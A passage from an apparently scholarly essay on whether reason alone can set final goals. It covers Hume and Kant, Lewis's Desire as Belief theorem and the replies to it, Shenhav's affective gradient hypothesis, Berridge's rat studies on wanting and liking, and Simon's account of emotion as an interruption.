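People often act without noticing any passion, as when they fill in a tax return or pay into a pension. Hume replies that some passions are calm, meaning that they "produce little emotion in the mind" and that we know them more by their effects than by how they feel. His examples include benevolence, resentment, love of life, kindness to children, and a general appetite for good and aversion to evil. Reasoning is calm too, so people mistake these passions for reason. When a person sticks to a plan despite temptation, Hume thinks a calm passion has outweighed a violent one. In *Of the causes of the violent passions*, he adds that once a passion has become a settled principle of action, it usually stops causing any agitation the person can sense.

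Hume's description of human beings probably involves felt affect. In *Of liberty and necessity*, he counts desire and aversion among the impressions that arise from good or evil, pain or pleasure, and by an impression he means something present to the mind. Even the passions that he says produce "little emotion" produce some. But his argument requires only a state that is not a belief and that gives an impulse, and it would still work if the impulse felt like nothing. A passion also need not aim at pleasure. Hume says that resentment makes him want an enemy punished regardless of any pleasure or advantage to himself.

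In *Desire as belief* (1988, reprinted 1999), David Lewis defended Hume's position while separating desire from feeling. He imagines that your department is choosing between two job candidates. Neiss is an affable old friend, and Meane is unpleasant but slightly better at philosophy. You reluctantly vote for Meane because you believe that hiring him would be good, all things considered. An opponent of Hume would say that your belief has overcome your desire. Lewis answers that you had two desires. Your desire to have Neiss as a colleague is warm, since you take pleasure in the prospect, and your desire to hire the best candidate is cold. He writes that "nobody ever said that only the warm desires can move us," so your vote for Meane still came from a desire.

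Hume's position is easier to defend but harder to test if it allows for cold desires, which involve no affect. *How Moral Knowledge Motivates*, a Durham University thesis, discusses the philosopher G. F. Schueler's example of a man who trudges dutifully to a committee meeting that he says he has no desire to attend. It objects that Humeans can find a desire here only by stretching the word to cover any way in which an agent might relate to a purpose. A desire in that sense needn't involve affect, so Hume's argument can't then show that choosing a goal requires affect.

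### Direction of fit

Michael Smith (1987), in *The Humean Theory of Motivation*, restated Hume's position using the idea of direction of fit, which philosophers usually explain with an example from Elizabeth Anscombe. A man goes round a shop with a shopping list, and a detective follows him, writing down everything he puts in his basket. If the detective's list doesn't match the basket, the list is wrong and he should correct it, but if the shopper's list doesn't match, the shopper should change what is in the basket. Beliefs are like the detective's list, and desires are like the shopper's.

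Smith explains the difference between belief and desire by what each state does. My belief that the window is shut tends to disappear when I see that it is open, but my desire for it to be shut tends to survive and disposes me to shut it. Smith argues that having a motivating reason involves, among other things, having a goal, and that having a goal means being in a state that the world has to fit. Such a state is a desire, so every motivating reason includes one. Hopes and wishes have the same direction of fit, but according to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, Smith doesn't consider this a deep objection and just restates the theory using Donald Davidson's broader term, "pro-attitude".

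This argument does not require feeling. Even a thermostat's setting differs from its temperature reading in roughly the way that desires differ from beliefs on Smith's account. His account is an action-based theory of desire, and if it is correct, an agent needs a pro-attitude to choose goals but does not need affect.

Philip Pettit replied in the same year, in *Humeans, anti-humeans, and motivation* (1987), that Smith had missed the central issue and hadn't settled it in Hume's favour. One difficulty is that even if everyone who acts has a desire, a belief might have produced it. A woman might want to save a stranger because she has come to believe that his life is worth saving. A single state might also be both a belief and a desire. Her conviction that helping is good might weaken when she meets evidence against it, as a belief should, and also dispose her to help. These roles don't conflict,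 because the conviction has to fit the facts about whether helping is good, but it disposes her to change whether the stranger gets help. Smith (1989) describes Mark Platts and John McDowell as holding that cognitive states alone can be motivating reasons, without a separate desire.

### Desires that reasons produce

Thomas Nagel, in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), accepts that anyone who acts has a desire, but denies that this supports Hume. He distinguishes unmotivated desires, such as hunger, which come over us, from motivated desires, which we reach by deliberating. Suppose a woman learns that she will move to Lisbon next year. She finds grammar dull and has no present wish to speak Portuguese, but she sees that she will need it and signs up for a class. We can now say that she wants to learn Portuguese, but on Nagel's view this is true because her future need moved her, so the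 desire doesn't explain why the need moved her.

A Humean will answer that she already had a standing desire for her own future good, one of Hume's calm passions. Nagel compares her case with logic. Someone who knows that the match is off if it rains, and that it is raining, concludes that the match is off. We can say that she believes in the rule of inference she used, but she didn't need that belief as an extra premise. If she did, she would need another rule to apply it, and so on without end. Similarly, a disposition to take one's future needs into account may be part of being rational rather than a further desire.

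Even if Nagel is right, this kind of reasoning more clearly extends existing goals than creates new ones. The woman has a reason to learn Portuguese because of what she will want next year, such as work and friends. Nagel argues similarly for altruism, claiming that other people's interests can give me reasons directly, as my own future interests can. An unfeeling agent that lived among people might acquire final goals by recognising their suffering as a reason to act. It is harder to see what the agent would recognise as a reason in a world where nothing had ever felt or wanted anything.

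### Kant on respect

Immanuel Kant gave reason a larger role than Hume did. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he describes a man whose own grief has extinguished all his sympathy for others. The man still helps someone in need, purely because it is his duty, and Kant thinks his action now has genuine moral worth for the first time. The man acts from respect for the moral law, which requires people to act only on principles that they could will everyone to follow. Kant says that respect is a feeling, but one that reason itself produces. In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), he adds that it is partly painful, because awareness of the law humbles our self-conceit. Hume thought that passion comes first and reason serves it, whereas Kant thought that this feeling follows from reason's recognition of the law.

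So Kant gives the feeling of respect a role in human moral motivation, but he doesn't think every rational being needs it. According to the *Critique*, a being without any sensibility could not feel respect, because it would have no inclinations to get in the way of reason. He also holds that a perfectly good will would follow the moral law of its own accord.

This is hard to reconcile with Kant's remark, which Chalmers quotes, that rational beings without pleasure or displeasure "would cognize all objects without being moved by them". The remark comes from students' notes on Kant's lectures on metaphysics, which scholars usually date to the 1770s, so he may have changed his mind before he wrote the *Groundwork*. Or the two views may be compatible. Beings without pleasure would be indifferent to objects such as food, money and company, but the moral law doesn't move anyone by being pleasant,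 so it might still move them.

Near the end of the *Groundwork*, Kant admits that it is beyond human reason to explain how pure reason could move anyone to act. A Humean will suspect that there is no explanation because pure reason never does.

### A chooser whose desires are beliefs

The most direct way for reason to choose final goals would be for desires to be beliefs of a certain kind. Imagine a chooser with no feelings who wants each thing exactly as much as she thinks it likely to be good. In decision theory, her wants are a value function V and her beliefs are a probability function P, so for any proposition A,

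V(A) = P(A is good).

Lewis named this thesis Desire as Belief and set out to refute it. To simplify, he treated A as either good or not good. He gave one proof against the thesis in 1988 and a simpler one in *Desire as belief II* (1996, reprinted 1999).

The proof takes V(A) to be a probability-weighted average, like the delivery drone's average utilities. It averages the agent's value u(w) for each complete way w that the world might be, using the probability of w given that A is true:

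V(A) = Σ P(w | A) u(w).

Suppose the agent learns that A is true. The possibilities in which A is false drop out, but they already counted for nothing in this sum. The others keep their relative probabilities, so V(A) stays the same. But if Desire as Belief is true, V(A) must now equal her new probability that A is good, which is her old probability that A is good given A. Therefore

P(A is good | A) = P(A is good).

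Learning that A is true must never change how likely an agent thinks it is that A is good. An agent may happen to satisfy this condition, but ordinary learning can make it stop doing so.

Suppose a town planner who has no feelings has moved away from her old town. She gives a probability of one half to the claim that the town will build a bypass, and one half to the claim that the bypass would be good, and treats the two claims as independent. A reliable friend then tells her only that at least one of them is true.

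| Possibility | Before the news | After the news |
|---|---|---|
| The town builds it, and it is good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| The town builds it, and it is not good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| The town doesn't build it, but it would be good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| The town doesn't build it, and it would not be good | 1/4 | 0 |
| Probability that the bypass is good | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Probability that it is good, given that the town builds it | 1/2 | 1/2 |

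Before the news, the planner's desire for the bypass and her belief that it is good could both be 1/2. The news raises her belief to 2/3. But it rules out only a possibility in which there is no bypass, so by the formula her desire stays at 1/2, and the two no longer match. If she then learned that the town was building the bypass, her belief would fall back to 1/2, because that alone would make her friend's statement true, leaving her no special reason to think the bypass good.

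J. Robert G. Williams (2010) explains in *Counterfactual desire as belief* that the same news breaks the match whatever the numbers, as long as all four possibilities start with some probability. Hájek and Pettit (2004) argue in *Desire Beyond Belief* that it doesn't help either to weaken the thesis so that desire only has to be close to belief, or proportional to it.

### Ways round the theorem

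In *Desire, belief and expectation*, Broome (1991) proposes that a rational person wants a thing to the extent of its expected goodness. This is the average goodness of the world across the ways the thing might come about, weighted by how likely each way is if the thing does come about. If a world with a good bypass scores 1 and a world with a bad one scores 0, the planner's expected goodness for the bypass is 1/2 both before and after her friend's news, which matches her desire both times. Her beliefs about how likely and how good each outcome is still determine everything she wants.

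Lewis called a thesis like this Desire by Necessity. Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on ‘Desire as Belief’*, reports that Lewis considered it comparatively unproblematic and did not try to refute it. Lewis did object that it was the wrong form of opposition to Hume, because it makes all rational agents desire the same objective good. That form is the most interesting one for the question of whether reason could set final goals. But Broome thinks Humeans should also accept his thesis. They could say that an outcome is good for an agent because she values it, and the equation would still hold, so it can't show whether belief or desire comes first. Ittay Nissan-Rozen later proved, in *A triviality result for the “Desire by Necessity” thesis*, that Broome's thesis and three other conditions he considers reasonable can hold together only in trivial cases. Broome's thesis is therefore consistent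 with decision theory, but may not be consistent with every further condition we might want to add.

Byrne and Hájek (1997), in *David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory*, strengthened Lewis's result and suggested three ways to escape it. One is to say that it applies only to impossibly idealised agents. Another is to deny that decision theory can express what Hume's opponents believe. The third is to use causal decision theory, which values an act by what it would bring about, not by what it would be evidence for. After her friend's news, the planner thinks the bypass is good with probability 2/3. Learning that the town was building it would lower this probability, but if she could make the town build it, that wouldn't make the bypass any less good. She could therefore value it at 2/3, as Desire as Belief requires. Robert Williams replies that a version of the contradiction returns under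 popular formulations of causal decision theory, for instance when an agent already knows the relevant chances. He prefers to question Lewis's assumption that someone can learn any proposition as her only new information. It isn't clear that anyone could learn a bare fact about a bypass without changing her views about what is good at all.

Hájek and Pettit point out that the proof holds the meaning of "A is good" fixed as the agent's beliefs change. If "good" means something like "I approve of it", the content of the belief can shift with the agent's state of mind and keep matching her desires. Lewis thought this too easy. It is also of little use to an agent without feelings if approval is itself an affective attitude, because she would then approve of nothing. A version based on "right" suits her better. If the right act is the one that maximises expected goodness by the agent's own probabilities,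 the content of "right" changes with her beliefs, and she doesn't need to approve of anything.

Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, describe each possible world as a pair, with one part for the facts and another for what is good. If an agent treats the two parts as independent, purely factual news never changes her purely evaluative beliefs, and Desire as Belief survives every such update. The friend's news is different because it connects a fact with a value. Bradley and List argue that once there is such a connection, we should expect that learning A may change how desirable A seems. They conclude that three claims can't all be true:

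- The desire for a thing always equals the belief that it is desirable.
- Learning that a thing is true never changes the desire for it.
- There are sometimes correlations between a thing's being true and its being desirable.

Humeans reject the first claim. A defender of Desire as Belief can reject either of the others, but both options have drawbacks. Rejecting the third by making facts and values independent would prevent the chooser from learning what is good through factual evidence. For example, learning that an expert recommends the bypass couldn't change her mind about whether it is good. Rejecting the second means that she may change how much she values a complete world, even though its description already includes what is good in it. Bradley and List defend this with the example of an athlete who is better at the high jump than at sprinting, and so prefers worlds where the standard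 of athleticism favours jumpers. If she learned that she would sprint well, she might prefer worlds where it favours sprinters. This is plausible for someone who wants to do well by whatever standard applies, but less so for a chooser who wants only what is good.

A later paper, Bradley and Stefánsson's *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance* (2016), gives up the second claim and still refutes every version of the thesis with just two levels of goodness. It argues that versions with more levels are consistent, provided that the content of propositions about value isn't fixed. Campbell goes further and rejects Lewis's proof. He argues that if Desire as Belief is true, the probability that A is good must equal the probability of a good outcome given A, so the planner could never have had the probabilities in the last column of the table. He concedes that Lewis might answer with his own earlier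 work, which purports to show that no proposition can behave this way.

Unless Campbell is right, Lewis's theorem rules out a chooser who meets five conditions. She wants each thing exactly as much as she thinks it likely to be good, and she always means the same thing by "good". She also values each proposition by what its truth would indicate, keeps her values for complete worlds fixed, and can learn any proposition. The theorem doesn't rule out Broome's chooser, who wants things according to their expected goodness and whose beliefs may settle all her desires.

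Neither result bears directly on feeling. If Lewis had refuted every version of the thesis, he would have shown that a rational agent needs values that its beliefs don't determine, but the drone has such values and feels nothing. Broome's equation could describe an agent with no feelings, but it doesn't follow that such an agent would act on its beliefs about what is good, as Chalmers's Vulcans do.

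The equation also takes beliefs about goodness as given. Broome's chooser could believe that the best possible world is the one with the most blades of grass, and her desires would still match her beliefs. She could choose her final goals by reason alone only if she could also use reason to find out whether that belief was true.

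## Whether feeling is the only source of value in human choice

Broome's chooser wants things according to how good she expects them to be, so she needs some way of telling what is good. People might do this by feeling, as when someone choosing a restaurant imagines eating at each one and goes where the thought feels best. Most psychologists give feelings some part in such choices, but in *The affective gradient hypothesis* the psychologist Amitai Shenhav proposes that affect is the only kind of value that drives human action, including careful planning and resistance to temptation. He makes an exception only for behaviour that doesn't depend on value, such as some habits.

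### Four other roles for feeling

Shenhav contrasts his proposal with four roles that other theories give to feeling. The choice of a restaurant shows how they differ.

| Role of feeling | How a woman chooses where to eat |
|---|---|
| A read-out of value | She estimates which meal is worth most to her. Her pleasure or regret reflects the estimate but doesn't affect it. |
| A source of learned value | She enjoyed the noodles last month. Her brain stored a value based on that enjoyment, and the stored value now guides her. |
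| An input to value | She considers how each meal would feel, along with its price, and her present mood may also sway her. |
| A separate "hot" system | A craving for chips pulls her one way, and a "cold" estimate of what is good for her pulls her the other way. |

Many theories combine several of these roles. Damasio's theory of somatic markers, bodily signals that mark options as good or bad, mainly gives feeling the third role. Shenhav objects that all four roles allow for a kind of value that isn't feeling. The theories must then explain where this other value comes from, or how the brain turns feelings about meals, films and partners into it. If feeling also affects choice on its own, they must explain how the brain weighs it against this other value.

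### How the gradient works

Shenhav defines affect broadly. In this definition, affect varies continuously in valence and in arousal, which is how activated or calm a person feels. It includes nearly neutral states, such as mild satisfaction with lunch, and feelings that last only a moment, such as the dread of having left one's coffee at home. A person can also have several feelings at once, such as excitement and anxiety about the same performance.

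According to the hypothesis, every state of affairs that a person can bring to mind has affective features, much as every visible object has a colour. These features arise whether she is experiencing, remembering or imagining the state, and whether an advertisement brings it to mind or she thinks of it deliberately. She feels its affect more strongly when it seems nearer, more likely or more vivid.

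Each action open to her would make some of these states more likely and others less likely. The resulting differences in expected feeling form a gradient, and her behaviour follows it towards states that would feel better.

Shenhav's main example is someone facing a grant deadline. He gives no formula and leaves open how the brain combines different feelings, but invented numbers show how the idea could work. Suppose a scientist is deciding whether to write or check her email the day before the deadline. Missing it would feel terrible (−8), and another hour of writing would lower the chance of missing it by 25 percentage points, which is worth 8 × 0.25 = 2. Winning the grant would feel wonderful (+9), but the hour raises her chance of winning by only 5 points. The result is also months away, so the thought of it counts half as much and adds only about 0.2 (9 × 0.05 × 0.5). Opening her email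 offers a 50% chance of pleasant news (+2), which is worth 1. She chooses to write because the hour of writing is worth about 2.2 in total, more than the email.

Then she gets a notification of a message from an old friend. Reading it would probably feel good (a 90% chance of +3, worth 2.7), so she opens it. Once she has read it, the attraction is gone and she returns to the application.

The calculation doesn't include the goal of finishing the application. An observer would say she had this goal, dropped it for a minute and took it up again. Shenhav accepts this as a description of what she did, but he thinks the goal emerged from her changing feelings and did not direct them.

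People also keep doing things without thinking about whether to stop. Hadi (2026), in *The Affective Gradient Hypothesis (Amitai Shenhav)*, describes a talk in which Shenhav gave the example of walking out of a lecture halfway through. Most listeners never consider leaving, but if a phone buzzes and the thought occurs to them, the idea immediately feels awful. Shenhav's laboratory calls this an "affective cliff".

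The hypothesis also gives a simple account of temptation as a conflict between feelings, rather than between emotion and reason. For a dieter looking at a dessert, eating it would feel good and being judged for gaining weight would feel bad. The stronger and more vivid feeling determines the choice.

### Ranking goals

Shenhav's main argument is that people need some way to choose between goals. Psychologists once had trouble explaining how the brain knows when to concentrate harder, because a little controller in the head would need another controller to guide it. They answered that the brain monitors errors and conflicts, and exerts more control when performance falls short of the goal. This works for laboratory tasks, where the experimenter sets the goal, but it doesn't explain how a scientist knows to spend the afternoon on her grant application rather than at the gym. Shenhav calls this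 the "homungoalus" problem.

He argues that the scientist can't simply pick the most rewarding goal, because how rewarding something is depends partly on what her goals are. Reaching a summit is more rewarding for someone who set out to climb the mountain. Ranking her goals in a fixed order won't work either, since people put up with hunger and pain for the sake of social goals. If expected feelings drive behaviour directly, she doesn't have to rank her goals.

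This is a good argument that something has to settle which goal an agent pursues, but it doesn't show that only affect can settle it. The delivery drone's utilities rank outcomes without feeling, and a brain might contain an unfelt ranking too. At the talk, Hadi suggested that a network of neurons could learn to settle into different patterns of activity and so switch between goals without a controller. Shenhav replied that the network would have to learn in advance what to do for every combination of situation and goal, and that even brushing one's teeth involves too many interruptions for that. His reply counts against responses learned in advance, but a brain could also compute an unfelt ranking as it went along.

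Explaining choices by affect may also leave open why people pursue different feelings. Some people seek excitement and go skiing, while others seek calm and go hiking. Shenhav suggests that this may depend on which experiences come to mind most easily and how those experiences feel. But he also considers that people may differ in which feelings they find most desirable. If they do, something other than the feelings themselves determines which ones a person pursues.

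### Valence as a common scale

Carruthers's account of decisions is similar, though it applies most clearly to intuitive decisions, which people make without reasoning in words. He reports that cognitive scientists increasingly regard valence as the common currency of these decisions, letting people compare things as different as a holiday and a new boiler. He thinks "common scale" may be a better term, because largely separate networks in the brain process positive and negative valence. People can still trade one off against the other, as when they accept a painful injection so they can holiday abroad.

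Shenhav's position is less clear. In his paper, he says that the brain may not need a common currency, because different feelings can influence actions directly and in parallel. He notes that it is hard to conjure a feeling for the difference between having sushi and tacos. But in the talk, according to Hadi, he said that all values share a single code. He also argued that if the brain had two separate value systems, it would need a homunculus to decide between them. The paper weakens this argument, because if many feelings can compete to control an action with nothing to decide between them, a feeling and an unfelt judgement could too.

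Carruthers also helps with the worry that the hypothesis makes everyone a hedonist. Shenhav writes that behaviour serves to increase expected positive affect and reduce expected negative affect, which seems to imply that people act only for their own future feelings. But a dying man who arranges an inheritance for his daughter doesn't expect to feel anything when she receives it. He may expect to feel relieved once he has signed the will, but only because he already cares about her.

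Carruthers rejects the theory that valence is a command to get more or less of an experience. He points out that if it were, and all decisions depended on valence, people would make every decision to get experiences for themselves. On his own theory, valence represents the thing itself as good or bad. The thought of the daughter's security feels good to the father now, and that feeling presents her security as worth bringing about. Shenhav could adopt this view, but he would have to say that people follow the feelings that imagined outcomes give them now, whatever they expect to feel later.

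### Feelings against money

Charpentier, De Neve and colleagues (2016), in *Models of Affective Decision Making*, tested whether feelings predict choices better than money does. They analysed data from 56 people who did two tasks. In one, participants chose between two shapes, which could win or lose them between 20p and £12. In some rounds they rated how happy they expected to be with the result, and in others how happy they were once they knew it. In the other task, they chose between a sure amount and a 50–50 gamble, with the same range of sums.

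The researchers used each person's ratings to fit a curve relating feelings to money:

F(x) = β|x|^ρ for gains, and F(x) = −β|x|^ρ for losses.

Here x is the amount, β sets how strong the feelings are, and ρ sets how quickly they level off as the amount grows. For expected feelings, ρ averaged about 0.51, so people expected winning £10 to feel only about 1.4 times as good as winning £5. The researchers then used these curves to predict the same people's gambles, and compared the results with those of five models based on money. Three of the five came from prospect theory, an influential account of how people choose under risk. The models based on feelings did better in 99 of 100 splits of the data.

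This result is impressive because the ratings came from a separate task. But the models represented feelings as a curve over amounts of money. If the brain valued money along that curve without feeling, and feelings only reflected that value, the curve would predict the gambles just as well. In a further analysis that included both the reported feelings and the amounts, the feelings still independently helped predict choices. This shows that amounts of money don't capture everything that matters to people, but it doesn't rule out an unfelt value that both the feelings and the choices reflect.

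Another finding is difficult for Shenhav to explain. People felt the loss of a sum no more intensely than a win of the same size, yet they gave more weight to their feelings about the loss when a gamble involved both. So the strength of the feelings alone didn't determine the choice. Charpentier and colleagues suggest that people may pay more attention to losses when the two compete, and Shenhav could say that this attention makes the loss more vivid. He would then need to explain, without appealing to another kind of value, what directs the attention.

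People also expected wins and losses to affect them more than they did, and this error grew with the amount won or lost. Shenhav argued in his talk that people are usually wrong about which situation they will end up in, and less often about how a given situation will feel. But participants in this experiment knew which outcome they were rating, so people may be worse at predicting their feelings than he thinks. The error is still compatible with his hypothesis, because people could act on mistaken expectations.

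### Feelings about other people's offers

In *Separable neural signals for reward and emotion prediction errors* (2025), Heffner, Frömer and colleagues recorded brain activity while people learned about others in social situations. The study followed four earlier experiments in which 1,016 people played the ultimatum game or a variant of it. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money, and if the other rejects the split, neither gets anything.

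Before seeing an offer, participants predicted how much they would get and how they would feel, marking the feeling on a grid of valence and arousal. After seeing it, they marked how they actually felt. The researchers then compared two prediction errors, one for the money and one for the feeling. In the first experiment, with 364 people, an offer that felt worse than expected predicted rejection more strongly than an offer that was smaller than expected (coefficients of −1.92 and −1.10, on comparable scales).

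Feelings did not consistently predict choices better than money did. When the researchers ignored expectations and looked only at what people experienced, the size of the offer predicted rejection better than the feeling did. In a variant where both responses gave participants the same payoff, their own earnings could not determine the choice. Feeling worse than expected still predicted punishment there, but not significantly better than receiving a lower offer than expected.

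In *Emotion and prediction errors*, a commentary published in December 2025, Vollberg, Stussi and colleagues questioned whether surprise matters when it is measured as the gap between how an outcome feels and how a person expected it to feel. When a model of the newer data included both the feeling and the surprise, only the feeling predicted behaviour. For money, both the amount and the surprise predicted behaviour. One possible explanation is that people's reports of how they feel already reflect their surprise.

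These experiments don't test Shenhav's hypothesis directly, because they measured how people felt about an offer rather than how they expected to feel after accepting or rejecting it. A sense of unfairness could also cause both the bad feeling and the rejection.

*Expected Valence Predicts Choice in a Recurrent Decision Task* comes closer to a test. In its two experiments, the pleasantness people expected from an outcome predicted their decisions, but their current feelings did not. However, in the two experiments in *Time matters*, current feelings, short-term expectations and long-term expectations each predicted choices in some situations, with large differences between people. Hadi describes another study from Shenhav's laboratory, in which people listed their goals for the next day and the likely results of pursuing or neglecting each one. How bad it would feel to neglect a goal was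 a better predictor of whether they pursued it than how good it would feel to achieve it.

All of this is evidence that expected feelings and choices are correlated. To show that only feelings give outcomes value, researchers would have to change the feelings while holding everything else constant, and see whether pursuit changed too. Experiments on rats have come closer to this by separating pleasure from pursuit.

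### Wanting without liking

Since the late 1980s, the neuroscientist Kent Berridge has argued that animals use different brain systems to pursue rewards and to enjoy them. He uses "wanting" for the pull that a reward, or a cue for it, has on behaviour, and "liking" for the pleasure of having the reward.

Berridge measures liking in rats by how they react to tastes. When a rat tastes sugar, it sticks out its tongue rhythmically and licks its paws, and when it tastes something bitter, it gapes and shakes its head. Human babies react to sweet and bitter tastes in similar ways. These reactions may not show felt pleasure, since rats make them even after surgeons have disconnected the upper parts of their brains. But in normal rats the reactions change with hunger and learning, so they aren't a fixed reflex to a taste.

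In 1989, when many scientists believed that dopamine caused pleasure, Berridge, Isabel Venier and Terry Robinson used a toxin to destroy rats' dopamine neurons. The rats stopped eating and needed tube feeding to stay alive, but they still showed the usual signs of liking a sugar solution placed in their mouths. Berridge and Robinson later found that such rats could also learn to dislike a sweet taste that had been followed by illness.

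Wanting can also increase while liking stays the same. When Berridge and Elliot Valenstein electrically stimulated the hypothalamus of rats, the rats ate more but didn't show more liking for the taste. In 2000, Cindy Wyvell and Berridge injected amphetamine, which raises dopamine levels, into the nucleus accumbens, a brain region involved in motivation. The rats had already learned to press a lever for sugar and to associate a cue with it. The injection made them press much more when the cue appeared, but they showed no more liking when they tasted sugar.

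Shenhav could reply that his hypothesis concerns the feelings an agent expects, and extra dopamine might make a rat expect more pleasure than it gets. A 2013 experiment by Mike Robinson and Berridge complicates this reply. Rats learned that a lever signalled a squirt of disgustingly salty water, and they came to avoid it. The researchers then used drugs to give them a strong appetite for salt, which they had never had before. When the lever next appeared, the rats rushed over and nibbled it, although they had not yet tasted salt in this new state and had only unpleasant experiences of it. Shenhav can still say that imagining a state produces a fresh feeling, which depends on the body's condition at the time. The thought of salt might feel good to a rat that needs it, even if all its memories of salt are bad.

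The most difficult case for him is a 2020 experiment by Shelley Warlow, Erin Naffziger and Berridge. Whenever a rat encountered a rod that gave electric shocks, they used a laser to activate cells in the rat's amygdala, a region involved in emotion and motivation. The rats kept returning to the rod and shocking themselves. They had felt the shocks many times, so unless the stimulation felt good enough to outweigh the pain, they were pursuing something they had every reason to expect would feel bad.

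Robinson and Berridge proposed in 1993 that addiction works in a similar way. Repeated drug use makes the wanting system more sensitive to drugs and their cues, so wanting can grow while the pleasure stays the same or fades. This would explain why someone who walks past the street where he used to buy heroin can relapse years after withdrawal has ended. In a 1991 study by Lamb and colleagues, volunteers with a history of heroin use worked for a low dose of morphine even though they rated its effects no differently from those of a placebo. They stopped working when they received only the placebo.

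Shenhav explains addiction with three kinds of expected feeling. A person may expect the drug to feel good, expect an unsatisfied craving to feel bad, and feel little about the long-term risks. The craving could explain why people keep taking a drug they no longer enjoy. It could even explain Lamb's result, if the volunteers felt a craving that their ratings of the drug didn't measure.

### Whether wanting is itself a feeling

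This suggests a broader defence of the hypothesis, that wanting is itself a kind of affect. Carruthers counts felt desires as affective states, and some evidence from brain imaging supports this. Knutson and Srirangarajan (2020) report that activity in the nucleus accumbens goes with positive arousal, roughly excitement, and predicts that people will approach something. Activity in the anterior insula goes with general or negative arousal and predicts avoidance. Researchers can therefore measure the feeling separately from the choice, so they could find evidence against the claim that human wanting is affective.

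Whether this saves the hypothesis depends on how the feeling affects behaviour. If someone takes a drug because craving is unpleasant and he expects relief, he is still moving towards a state he expects to feel better. That is Shenhav's hypothesis, and it implies that someone who expected no relief or pleasure would stop taking the drug.

But excitement might instead drive people towards something directly, whatever they expect to feel when they get it. This fits the rats with the rod better, and people who can't stop checking their phones may recognise it. Accepting it would mean giving up the central idea of the hypothesis, that behaviour follows a gradient of expected feelings. That would leave the weaker but still interesting claim that human action always involves some affective state.

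Carruthers's account allows one part of an emotion to move a person without the part that makes it feel bad. He says that appraising a situation as dangerous triggers an urge to flee and also produces negative valence, but the valence doesn't cause the urge. So a frightened man may start running before the prospect of feeling safer has influenced him.

A defender could also call any state that attracts an agent "affect", but that would make the hypothesis true by definition. *A critique of motivation constructs to explain higher-order behavior* makes the related complaint that researchers across psychology treat needs and motives as causes of behaviour without explaining what they are or how they produce it. Shenhav avoids much of this problem by describing the steps from an imagined outcome to an action, but those steps explain little if "affect" just means whatever makes an outcome attractive.

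So the broader defence probably doesn't work for the hypothesis as Shenhav states it. Expected feelings clearly influence what people choose, and most human wanting may involve feeling. But rats, at least, can want something without expecting to enjoy it, and nobody has shown that humans are different.

### What would follow for other agents

If Shenhav's hypothesis were true, a person who lost all affect would stop pursuing goals. Shenhav leaves open how much the person would still do through reflexes, habits and following rules, and studying patients with severe apathy is one way to find out. Carruthers notes that scientists attribute valence to almost every creature that can learn what is good or bad for it, including insects and snails, so many animals might depend on affect too.

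But the hypothesis wouldn't show that every possible agent needs feelings. Shenhav compares his account with model predictive control, a technique used in self-driving cars. The car predicts what will happen over a short period, scores the possible outcomes, chooses its next move and repeats the process. This method doesn't require the scores to be feelings. In the grant example, the −8 for missing the deadline could represent dread or just be an entry in a table of penalties, and writing would score best either way.

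At Shenhav's talk, Rosa Cao asked whether a reinforcement learning researcher could say that the goal is to maximise affect. Shenhav agreed that his idea was not a radical departure for anyone already committed to a single value function. But he said that standard reinforcement learning assumes a fixed goal and needs values for all possible actions in advance, whereas his account needs only predictions of a few outcomes and how they would feel. However, a program could also work with predictions of a few outcomes.

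Someone might reply that a program's scores don't make anything matter to it, and that only feeling could. This is a claim about what valuing is. The affective gradient hypothesis can't settle that claim because it is about how people choose their actions.

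## How affect narrows the options in practical reasoning

An agent that already values some things above others still has to work out what to do, often in a hurry. Jones (2006), in *Quick and Smart?*, describes a growing agreement among philosophers and psychologists that emotions help people do this. On this view, human beings need emotions because they have poor information and limited attention and computing power, though an infinite mind without a body might not need them. Affect could then be necessary for choosing well in practice, even if it isn't the only source of value.

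### Too many possibilities

A woman who can choose among ten actions at each step has 100 sequences of two actions to consider and 10⁵ = 100,000 sequences of five. Examining all the five-action sequences at one a second would take her almost 28 hours. If each action can also turn out in two ways, there are 20⁵ = 3.2 million possible courses of events, and she would need 37 days. But if she considers only three actions at each step and only the likelier result of each, she can examine the remaining 3⁵ = 243 sequences in about four minutes.

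To save time, an agent has to discard most options without first tracing their consequences. Dennett's *Cognitive Wheels* (1984) illustrates how hard this is with a story about robots. A robot's spare battery is on a wagon in a room with a time bomb. The first robot knows that the bomb is on the wagon too, but it pulls the wagon out without realising that the bomb will come with it. Its designers build a second robot that works out the consequences of its actions, and it is still proving that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls when the bomb explodes. They tell a third robot to ignore irrelevant consequences. It sits outside the room, listing thousands of consequences to ignore, until the bomb goes off.

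Philosophers call this the frame problem, after a narrower problem in logic-based AI. Ransom's *Why Emotions Do Not Solve the Frame Problem* divides it in two. An agent has to find the actions and consequences worth considering within a known context, and it also has to recognise which context it is in. Whether it matters that there is no milk in the fridge depends on whether the agent is at the supermarket, has any money or is about to go on holiday, and it stops mattering if an earthquake starts.

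### Emotion as an interruption

In *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition*, Simon (1967) responded to the complaint that computer models of thinking had no emotions and pursued only one goal at a time. He thought a system that does one thing at a time could serve many goals without a mechanism for emotion. It can put its goals in a queue, or judge each option by several criteria at once. It also needs rules for when to stop searching. It could stop when it has fully achieved its goal, found something good enough, run out of time, or tried a set of methods and failed. Simon called the last two rules "impatience" and "discouragement", but a program can follow them without feeling either.

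In a queue, an urgent goal has to wait for the goals ahead of it, so Simon added an interrupt mechanism. One process monitors for urgent needs while the main task continues, and suspends the task when it detects one. The trigger may be a loud noise, a bodily need such as hunger, or a thought that makes the person anxious. Simon identified this mechanism with emotion, or at least with much of what people call emotional behaviour.

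This account explains why emotion often fades with practice. A beginner on a bicycle keeps breaking off a conversation to attend to the road, but a skilled cyclist has learned to talk and balance at once, so needs fewer interruptions. It also explains why dealing with other people is so emotional, since they are the most unpredictable part of most people's surroundings.

Simon was describing functional affect. He assumed that feelings come from the bodily arousal that follows an interruption, and he mostly left them out of the theory. Ordinary computers also interrupt one program to run another, and few people think the computers feel alarm. The theory also doesn't explain how the watching process detects what is urgent. A loud noise is easy to detect, but a doctor's quiet remark can be just as urgent, and detecting that would require solving the problem of relevance.

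### Emotion and salience

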